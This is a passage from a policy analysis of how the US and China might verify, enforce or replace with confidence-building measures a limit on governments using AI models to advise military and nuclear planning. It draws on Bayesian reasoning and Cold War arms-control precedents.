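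Some of Reagan's officials wanted a stricter standard than Nitze's. A 1985 report to Congress, quoted in O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991), called strict compliance with every provision "fundamental". The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* rejected the assumption that violations didn't matter if they brought little advantage. Under such a standard, one aide who asked an AI adviser a forbidden question would put a government in breach, and neither Washington nor Beijing could be sure of preventing that.

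Under Nitze's standard, one aide's question to a model would usually be too small to matter, while a leadership that relied on a model throughout a crisis would be a serious concern. But a single question can lead to that kind of reliance within hours. After the collision at sea, the model's answer to an aide could become the half-page that the leader reads before choosing an option.

The acts that break an agreement's text may also differ from the acts that seriously undermine it. Under the listed-machines clause, an officer who left a translation model on a listed computer would break the agreement without endangering anyone. A leader who took a model's advice all week on an unlisted tablet would not break it. Daley recommends that states agree in advance which breaches are significant. For AI advice, they might choose repeated use by a listed planning office, or any use to write military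 options during a declared crisis.

Officials who oppose an agreement can also demand an impossible standard of proof. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, gives an example from the first strategic arms talks. President Richard Nixon told American negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was unlikely to accept. An opponent of limits on AI advice could likewise cite the aide's personal phone to demand impossible proof, although the phone is a real gap in verification.

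### How far one sign should change a suspicion

Suppose American analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that China is breaking a limit, and they watch for one sign, such as a supplier's leak. The sign appears in 30 per cent of years when a state is cheating and in 10 per cent of years when it is complying, perhaps because a journalist has misunderstood a contract. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for AI advice.

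Bayes' rule gives the chance of cheating once the sign has appeared:

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 43%

Out of 100 such cases, 20 states would be cheating, and six of them would show the sign. Eight of the 80 honest states would show it too, so six of the 14 states with the sign would be cheating.

If the sign does not appear, the probability that a government is cheating falls only to 16 per cent (0.14 ÷ 0.86), because most governments that cheat don't show it either. A year without the sign is therefore weak evidence of compliance.

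Several independent signs of cheating can be much stronger evidence than one. If each sign is three times as likely under cheating as under compliance, each triples the odds of cheating. Three such signs would raise the odds from 1 to 4 (20 per cent) to 27 to 4 (about 87 per cent).

Analysts who start with different suspicions will still disagree after seeing the same evidence:

| Suspicion beforehand | After a year with no sign | After one sign | After three independent signs |
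|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 14% | 59% |
| 20% | 16% | 43% | 87% |
| 60% | 54% | 82% | 98% |

O'Neill stresses that such disagreement need not come from prejudice, because what analysts already know about a government is also evidence. But a sign that convinces a hawk in Washington may not convince a more trusting colleague.

The sign is also much less useful if only five people near the leader are cheating. Suppose it then appears in 11 per cent of years instead of 30. Seeing it would raise suspicion from 20 to 22 per cent, and not seeing it would leave suspicion almost unchanged.

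Better monitoring can make a "guilty" result less convincing. In O'Neill's model, an inspected state decides whether to cheat, knowing how good the monitoring is. With a poor test, the state cheats 53 per cent of the time, and a "guilty" result means a 63 per cent chance that it cheated. A better test catches more cheating and raises fewer false alarms, so the state cheats only 12 per cent of the time. But a "guilty" result then means only a 50 per cent chance of cheating, because the observer knows the state was unlikely to cheat in the first place. O'Neill concludes that governments should judge monitoring by its consequences rather than by how certain it makes them feel. A treaty on AI advice could therefore deter most cheating and still leave analysts unsure whether any given alarm was real.

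### Signs that share a cause

The figure of 87 per cent depends on the three signs being independent, which they rarely are. If three newspapers quote the same anonymous official, the second and third reports add no evidence, and suspicion should stay at 43 per cent. Signs of different kinds can also share an innocent cause. For example, a ministry that installs a translation system may buy servers, advertise for engineers and send more encrypted traffic in the same month.

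Suppose a translation project produces all three signs in one year out of 20, whether or not the state is cheating. Each sign still appears in 30 per cent of cheating years and 10 per cent of honest ones overall. Seeing all three would then raise the estimated probability of cheating from 20 per cent to only about 25 per cent. One sign by itself seemed to justify a higher estimate, but the translation project is now a more likely explanation than cheating. Analysts would therefore need to ask what else could have produced all the signs before combining them.

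A state that knows what its rival looks for can also suppress the evidence, for instance by warning its suppliers not to talk. If such precautions meant that the sign appeared in only 5 per cent of cheating years instead of 30 per cent, while honest states took no precautions, seeing the sign would lower the probability of cheating from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. Analysts who did not know about the precautions would still treat it as evidence of cheating.

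A government could plant false evidence that it was breaking the agreement. China might leak a false story about a secret AI adviser, wait for an American accusation, then open the office to show it was empty. The next American accusation would be less credible even if it were true. China could also try to identify an informer by telling each suspect a different false story and seeing which one Washington repeated. Someone else, such as an exile group that wanted the agreement to fail, could forge a log.

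Reasoning about what a clever cheat would do can become circular. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion. Some commentators doubted it was a test because the sea there would have been too rough, but O'Neill notes that a state might choose a place precisely because it seems unlikely. Even so, in O'Neill's model, making cheating harder makes it less likely overall. A rule that forces officers to leave the building to consult a model should likewise make cheating somewhat less likely, even though a determined cheat would leave the building anyway.

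### When cheating stops paying

For a secret AI adviser, which costs almost nothing to try, Coe and Vaynman's condition reduces to a simple comparison. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is what the cheat would lose if caught, and *G* is what it gains from the forbidden advice. The loss includes the benefits of the agreement and any penalties. This version assumes that the cheat keeps its gain even if it is caught.

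| Value of the secret advice, compared with the loss if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 1% |
| 10% | More than 10% |
| 50% | More than 50% |
| 95% | More than 95% |
| 120% | No chance is high enough |

Someone who thinks a model mainly saves officers some typing would choose a row near the top, where occasional leaks and inspections might be enough, while someone who thinks it could decide a war would choose one near the bottom and need near-certain detection or a much heavier penalty. In the earlier illustration, a secret kept by five people had about a 5 per cent chance of exposure in a year in an open society and 0.5 per cent in a closed one. Those chances would deter cheating only if a year of secret advice were worth less than a twentieth of the loss in the open society, or a two-hundredth in the closed one.

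People who consider AI advice decisive therefore have the strongest reason to want a limit on a rival but the weakest reason to trust one. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly found that arms control has historically succeeded most often when a weapon was not especially valuable. States have widely renounced chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, which are far more destructive and more useful to the states that have them.

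The relevant gain is the one the potential cheat expects, which its rival may misjudge. If Chinese leaders believed that models gave poor advice in a crisis, *G* would be negative and they would avoid the models even without a treaty. American analysts who considered the same models decisive would keep suspecting the Chinese leaders of cheating, and a finding that those leaders had complied would not show that monitoring had deterred them.

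### What false accusations do to deterrence

A Verifier that accuses too readily gives an honest state less reason to stay honest. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a study from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, include this effect in their condition for compliance. In a simplified form, which assumes that an accusation costs an honest state as much as a guilty one, cheating does not pay when

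(*d* − *f*) × *L* > *G*

where *d* is the chance of an accusation if the state cheats and *f* is the chance if it complies. If the Verifier accused whenever it saw the single sign from the earlier example, *d* would be 30 per cent and *f* would be 10 per cent. The deterrent effect would be the same as a 20 per cent chance of detection with no false alarms.

Suppose the Verifier watches for three independent signs of this strength. It can accuse after seeing any one of them or wait for more:

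| Signs needed for an accusation | Chance of accusing a cheat in a year | Chance of accusing an honest state | Difference | Chance that an accusation is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 66% | 27% | 39 points | 38% |
| At least two | 22% | 3% | 19 points | 66% |
| All three | 3% | 0.1% | 3 points | 87% |

The last column assumes the same initial suspicion of 20 per cent. The first rule deters cheating best, but most of its accusations are wrong. An honest state could expect a false accusation about every four years, so an agreement would be unlikely to survive under this rule. Waiting for all three signs makes false accusations very rare, but the Verifier would miss 97 per cent of cheats in any year.

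A detection rate alone does not show this trade-off. In 1979 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, said that American intelligence agencies rated verification "high confidence" if they had at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation. O'Neill objects that a government could score 100 per cent by always declaring a violation. Anyone who claims that verification of a treaty on AI advice would detect 90 per cent of violations should therefore also give the rate of false accusations.

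How sure a government should be before it accuses depends on the costs of each mistake. In O'Neill's framework, if *B* is the benefit of accusing a cheat instead of staying silent, and *C* is the cost of accusing an honest state, an accusation is worthwhile when the chance of cheating is above

*C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If a false accusation would do four times as much harm as a correct one would do good, the threshold is 80 per cent, and the Verifier in the example should wait for all three signs. If the harm would be only half as large as the good, the threshold falls to 33 per cent, and one sign is enough. A government that considers secret AI advice very dangerous will therefore accuse on weaker evidence and be wrong more often.

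Even the number of physical weapons can be disputed. A newspaper report in the same CIA file as Nitze's speech describes a dispute in early 1988 over how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union had. Moscow had declared 650. According to unnamed sources, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci asked the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate. Analysts assessing the use of AI advice would have no missiles to count, so their judgments would be more open to political pressure.

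### A breach that lasts one evening

Nitze's standard requires detection in time to respond, but a planning staff could start and finish an important breach in one evening. After an afternoon collision, officers might consult a model at five, the leader choose an option at eight, and ships move by midnight. Harack and colleagues distinguish between when the Prover acts, when it commits to a record of what it did, when the Verifier checks that record, and when enforcement follows. If the Verifier sampled declared systems weekly, the check could come several days after the ships had moved.

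Daley argues similarly that detecting a secret training run after someone has copied the finished model provides information but not a warning. Inspectors may have months to interrupt a training run, however, whereas a model may give an officer the useful part of its advice within a minute of a request.

Speed affects deterrence as well as defence. If the Verifier could catch cheats early enough to stop them from benefiting, they would gain only when they escaped detection. Cheating would then not pay when

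*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If the gain from cheating equalled the loss from being caught, early detection would deter cheating whenever its probability exceeded 50 per cent. With late detection, even certainty of being caught would only make the expected loss equal the gain. If the gain were nine times the loss, early detection could deter cheating when its probability exceeded 90 per cent, but late detection could not deter it at all. Technical checks on advice are likely to be late, so deterrence has to depend more on the penalty.

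A crisis would also make cheating more tempting. In an ordinary week, secret advice might be worth 5 per cent of what the state would lose if caught, so even a modest risk of detection would deter cheating. On the night of the collision, the advice might be worth 80 per cent, while the chance of detection stayed the same. A leader who expected war within days would also care less about losing an agreement next year. The limit is therefore most likely to fail during a crisis, when the other side most needs it.

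Rumours of a breach would be hardest to check at the same moment. A false report that Chinese planners had switched on a forbidden model could lead American planners to switch on theirs, and China might then detect a real breach. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Germany and Britain held back from bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, until German aircraft bombed central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. A study they cite of 48 wars between states found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

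### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked in 1961 what should happen after a state detects a violation. Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), written for the RAND Corporation, had argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. The *p* in the deterrence condition should therefore be the chance that the other side both detects a breach and acts on it. If a state has a 40 per cent chance of detecting a breach but would respond to only half the breaches it detects, *p* is 20 per cent.

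According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé doubted that world opinion would punish a violator for long, because people forget. He also expected the injured country to hesitate if a strong reaction might endanger policies it cared about more. For instance, an American president might overlook a suspected breach of an AI limit to protect a trade deal.

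Iklé distinguished between restoring the military balance that would have existed without the agreement and going further to punish the cheat. Restoration would be unusually easy with AI advice. A government that had stopped its planners from using models could let them start again within the hour, whereas replacing scrapped missiles takes years. That speed would limit the harm from a breach once the other side discovers it. But restoration is a weak deterrent, as Iklé pointed out, because the cheat gains if nobody notices and ends up no worse off than without a treaty if somebody does.

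Punishing a violation also harms the country that does it, for example through higher military spending and a faster arms race. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that the United States had repeatedly failed to impose serious consequences for Soviet violations and that the INF Treaty lacked penalties for new ones. Leaders may be even less willing to accept such harm over a few paragraphs of machine-written advice than over missiles.

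Iklé also thought the public had to see the evidence as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies of its Yellow Rain allegations, which accused the Soviet Union and its partners of using toxic weapons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Many allies concluded they could not trust American evidence. Roberts adds that some governments may have found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone.

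Governments often could not publish evidence about AI advice without exposing its source. Suppose an aide in Beijing tells the CIA that a model wrote the options on the night of the collision. Only six people were in the room, so publishing the details could send the aide to prison. A private complaint through the incident channel would carry a similar risk, because China would learn that someone had talked. If the United States said nothing and let its own planners use models again, it would be breaking the agreement too, and a leak in Washington could make it look like the first to cheat.

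Disputes over compliance can last for years when the evidence is incomplete. The United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty in 2014 and left the treaty five years later, in August 2019, even though Russia had to test the missile in the open air. The United States did not identify the missile until late 2017, partly to protect its intelligence sources, and NATO's members jointly declared Russia in violation in December 2018. Meanwhile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, Washington considered new missiles of its own, both to press Russia to comply and to prepare for the treaty's collapse.

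The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* looks for answers to Iklé's question in four cases: German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles, an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. The violations in all four are undisputed. Even the Reagan administration and the Arms Control Association, which often disagreed about Soviet compliance, both called the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation. The cases therefore offer little guidance to a government that is 43 per cent sure of a violation and cannot say why.

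Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides could assess how well verification tools work, publishing its conclusions and how uncertain they are while keeping its methods secret. A similar panel could examine a disputed server log. It would be less useful for the aide's report, because a panel with Chinese members would have to learn enough about the source to judge it.

States could also match the response to the strength of the evidence. Daley proposes graduated consequences for breaches of limits on AI training, such as closer inspection or the suspension of access to each other's markets. Under a limit on AI advice, one sign of a breach might justify an extra inspection of a listed office, while three independent signs might justify suspending the agreement. An unnecessary inspection would harm an honest state much less than a public accusation would. But if one sign were enough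 to trigger an inspection, a rival could plant false evidence to get a look inside a planning office.

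## What states can still agree when compliance cannot be checked

A government can match its response to the strength of the evidence only if it has some evidence. If a few people near the leader use a model on an unlisted computer, the other side may see no sign of it for years. A government then has to decide whether a limit is worth having if it rests only on the rival's word.

### The case against an unverifiable limit

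The main objection is that such a limit restrains the honest side and gives the other an advantage. If the United States signed a total ban on AI advice, Pentagon lawyers would turn it into orders, and officers who broke them would risk their careers. China's leaders could sign the same text and tell one planning cell to ignore it. According to an analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Beijing favours arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat and knows that the rule of law will hold Americans to their promises. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, add that the stakes are high because AI could greatly increase a state's power.

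The disadvantage would also grow over time. American planners could switch their models back on within an hour of discovering a breach, but after five years without them they would know little about which questions the models answer badly, while the Chinese cell would have had five years of practice. Until the discovery, American analysts might also assume that their rivals needed days to produce options that a model was generating in minutes.

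Chinese officials could make the same argument about Washington, which keeps its military and intelligence uses of AI off its public list. If each side expects the other to cheat, each has a reason to cheat too, even if both would prefer that neither did. The Soviet germ weapons programme shows that this fear is realistic.

Governments have accepted many arms limits that nobody checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate are under no oversight. This finding is not evidence that states keep to those limits.

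### Why a state might keep its word anyway

One reply is that bad advice harms the government that takes it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises the concern that commanders under pressure will choose from machine-written lists that leave out more creative options. After the collision at sea, a model might offer five ways to respond with force but not a joint rescue of the sailors. A leader who chose from that list would be worse off whether or not the rival was also using a model.

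A state does better without the model when

*q* × *H* > *V*

where *V* is what it gains in a crisis from faster or fuller advice, *q* is the chance that a mistake by the model leads to a disastrous decision, and *H* is the harm that decision would do. If *H* is 200 times *V*, the state should give up the model once *q* is above 0.5 per cent. The rival's behaviour does not appear in the condition, so nobody has to verify it.

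A critic would answer that *V* depends on the rival's behaviour, because a staff facing an opponent with a model may need one to keep up. If the opponent's cheating tripled *V*, the threshold would rise to 1.5 per cent. A state that put *q* at 1 per cent would then give up its model only if it trusted the other side to do the same, which is the original problem. The reply also assumes that leaders can recognise bad advice, or at least fear it, and it supports careful review better than it supports a ban. If a review caught three-quarters of the dangerous mistakes, *q* would fall from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and the state would do best to keep both the model and the review.

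Another reply is that states would give up very little by accepting some limits. A rule that people must write the nuclear options for the head of state without using a model might affect a few dozen officers. If the rival cheated, the honest side would have lost only some convenience. This assumes that models add little to that job. That may be true now and false in three years, so such a limit would need an expiry date or a regular review.

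The last reply is that a pledge can change how a government runs its own offices. Once a president makes a promise, officials write orders, training courses and purchasing rules around it, and these affect staff who never think about the treaty. But this assumes that officials obey, and critics complain that they do so more in one country than in the other. That difference is harmless only if a government would want the rule for its own staff anyway.

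Chinese leaders may want some limits on AI advisers. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. If leaders worry about what their officers might learn from a model, they have a reason to restrict those officers' use of it whatever Washington does, although they could still exempt themselves.

### Three promises without inspectors

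In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their strategic nuclear missiles would no longer have targets. Their joint statement, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), called this the first time in the nuclear age that the two countries would not operate their forces day to day as if they were adversaries. According to the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four types of American missile then held no target data. The computers on the older Minuteman III required a target setting, so the Air Force set them to the open ocean. Either country could restore the targets in "seconds to minutes".

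The Arms Control Association reported that critics said the detargeting arrangement could not be verified and had no practical military significance, while supporters valued it as a symbol of better relations. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* saw one practical benefit in making a missile launched by accident less likely to start a war. But the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair and two colleagues wrote in 1997 that a Russian missile fired by accident would automatically return to its wartime target. If so, the benefit to Americans depended on Russian software that they could not inspect.

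The United States and China made a similar promise in June 1998, though the United States was already keeping it. Ten days later a Pentagon spokesman said that nobody had worked out any details yet and that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*.

The objection that one side might restrain itself while the other cheats has little force against detargeting, because a country that cheated would have gained a few minutes at most. An equivalent for AI advice would be to keep models switched off by default in the offices closest to the leader, and to require a named officer to record each time someone turned one on. Staff could turn a model back on in seconds, so the measure would not protect either country from the other, but it might stop officers from using the model out of habit.

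In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to withdraw tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield or for fighting at sea, without a treaty or mutual inspections. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded with similar promises on 5 October. Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons, but outsiders never got a reliable count of the Russian ones, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, especially on the weapons of its ground forces.

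Bush's decision still looks sensible, because the United States had good reasons to act even if Moscow cheated. With the Warsaw Pact gone, many of the shells would have been useful only for bombarding newly friendly territory. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Bush also wanted Soviet weapons in fewer and safer places. AI advisers are different because both governments are buying more of them. A pledge like the one in 1991 would suit only uses of AI that a military already regrets.

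The Soviet promise of June 1982 is the closest of the three to a promise about advice, because it concerned what planners would do in private. Leonid Brezhnev pledged that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. After German unification, historians read the files of the East German army, which had trained for war under Soviet command, and found exercises and plans from after the pledge that still included early nuclear strikes, in some cases before NATO had used a nuclear weapon. Exercises don't establish what Soviet leaders would have decided in a war, and Soviet planners were also preparing to fight for longer without nuclear weapons. But the planning did not match the promise, and the West found this out only because East Germany collapsed and its archives opened. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

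NATO did not suffer much, because its governments had never believed Brezhnev and did not change their plans. A limit on AI advisers would require the honest side to change what its staff do every day, so a rival's false promise would harm it more. The objection therefore holds for any broad ban that a state would keep only because its rival did, but it is weak against measures that each government would want to keep even if it discovered that the other had cheated.

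### Measures that need little or no checking

Most of the agreements states can still make are confidence-building measures. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026 would neither restrain American or Chinese AI development nor change the balance of AI power between the two countries. That limits what such measures can achieve, but it also means a state would gain little by cheating on them.

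**Incident notification.** Reuters reports that Tianjiao Jiang has proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, on which one side could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The two governments agreed on a channel in September, but as of mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

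The bigger doubt is whether anyone would answer. Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Reuters, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". The collision at sea would be over by then. The two sides could reduce the problem by letting a duty officer acknowledge a message at once without commenting on it. They could also send each other routine test messages, as the operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline did every hour during the Cold War. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

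**Exchange of doctrine and testing practice.** Each military could tell the other which tasks it lets models do and what tests a model must pass first, such as a test of how often it reports ship movements that never happened. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AI's commercial origins make this easier. Companies' standards and testing methods are already partly public, so an agreement can refer to them without exposing a secret programme.

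Perry World House also argues that diplomacy can keep up with AI, despite the common claim that the technology changes too fast, because armed forces take years to build a technology into their training, doctrine and routines. This is more convincing for nuclear planning than for office work, since the Pentagon opened its chatbot site to some three million people at once. But giving people access is only the first step in building a technology into their work, and an agreement on how planning staffs use models might well stay relevant longer than the models themselves.

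*Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019) explains why states tend to leave talks on limiting a new technology too late. They keep the technology secret so that rivals cannot copy it, but this also hides each side's progress from the other. By the time the leading state learns that others are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. Early limits appeal mainly to an unusually farsighted state that suspects its lead will be short. Canfil tests this argument on weather weapons, deep-sea launch systems and agreements made since 1850. Perry World House cites Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap* for a related obstacle, that states want to keep their options open while they are still adopting a technology.

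The early stage has passed for ordinary staff work, but it may not have passed for nuclear planning, where Shanahan saw no sign in 2025 that any state meant to put AI directly into its formal procedures. That supports the suggestion from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) that the two governments move their discussions of AI in nuclear operations down to the working level, among experts. These discussions could correct each side's wrong guesses about what the other's staff is supposed to do, provided both sides use terms the same way, but they would not show what the staff actually did. The unofficial American and Chinese glossaries still differ. *Preventing Blind Trust* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025) notes that "meaningful human control" is a developed idea on the Chinese side but is missing from the American list.

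**Joint exercises on AI error.** Retired officers from both countries could play through an invented collision using a public model in which the organisers had planted a mistake, such as a false report that destroyers had left port. Neither side would have to show its own systems or plans. The results would help governments estimate *q* in the condition above, which depends on how often models make dangerous mistakes and how often people fail to notice them. If 6 of 20 teams missed the planted mistake, the true rate of missed mistakes could plausibly lie anywhere between 15 and 52 per cent. That range is wide, but even its lower end would alarm a general who had assumed 1 per cent. Officers might play badly on purpose to mislead the other side, so each government should trust its own teams' results more.

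Each country could adopt similar rules in its own law without signing anything. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) published a proposal for American federal law to require a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, alongside cooperation with other countries. Congress went part of the way in its defence act for 2025, which made it American policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Like the international pledges, this policy covers carrying out a decision but not the advice that comes before it. A law on advice could require staff to label machine-written options and check their sources. Modern Diplomacy adds that each side could improve its commanders' training without waiting for the other.

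A rival state can learn from a published law which offices it covers, but not whether they comply. Such a law would mostly restrain subordinates. It would do least to restrain the leader, especially in China, where no independent court could enforce it.

The two governments could agree on two procedures for a crisis. Before either acts on a model's warning about the other's forces, a person would confirm the warning from a source that involved no model. If no attack was under way, the government would also use the channel and allow an hour for a reply. Each government would know whether the other had called and how long it had waited, but not whether anyone had confirmed the warning. A dishonest government might use the hour to move its ships, so neither side should promise to keep its own forces still while it waits.

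### An order of adoption

The United States and China have reasons to begin with a very limited agreement. In early 2026 both declined to join even a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel recalls that earlier AI talks turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. The first official session of 2026 was part of trade negotiations, where a quarrel over tariffs could easily end it. The two bureaucracies are also organized differently. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while Washington spreads it across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

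A sensible sequence would start with the steps that cost an honest government least if the other acts in bad faith:

1. Staff the incident channel and test it every day. Within weeks, each side would know whether the other answers and how quickly. If a routine test goes unanswered for two days, there is no point in negotiating a one-hour pause for a crisis.
2. Exchange definitions, doctrine and testing methods, beginning with nuclear planning. The two sides would find out whether they mean the same thing by "advice" and "control", and which kinds of model error worry them both. Those errors would supply the scenarios for an exercise.
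3. Hold exercises with planted mistakes. The results would suggest which safeguards help officers catch an error and which only slow them down, so that negotiators would not write a useless step into a crisis procedure.
4. Agree on the crisis procedure and rehearse it. A rehearsal would show who in each capital has to approve a reply, and which offices handle a model's warning on its way to the leader. National rules would need to cover those offices.
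5. Pass parallel national rules for the offices identified in the rehearsals. After a year or two, each government would know from its own audits how often its staff broke the rules and how much work they lost by obeying them. It could then judge whether to offer those offices for a listed-machines clause, with foreign inspectors.
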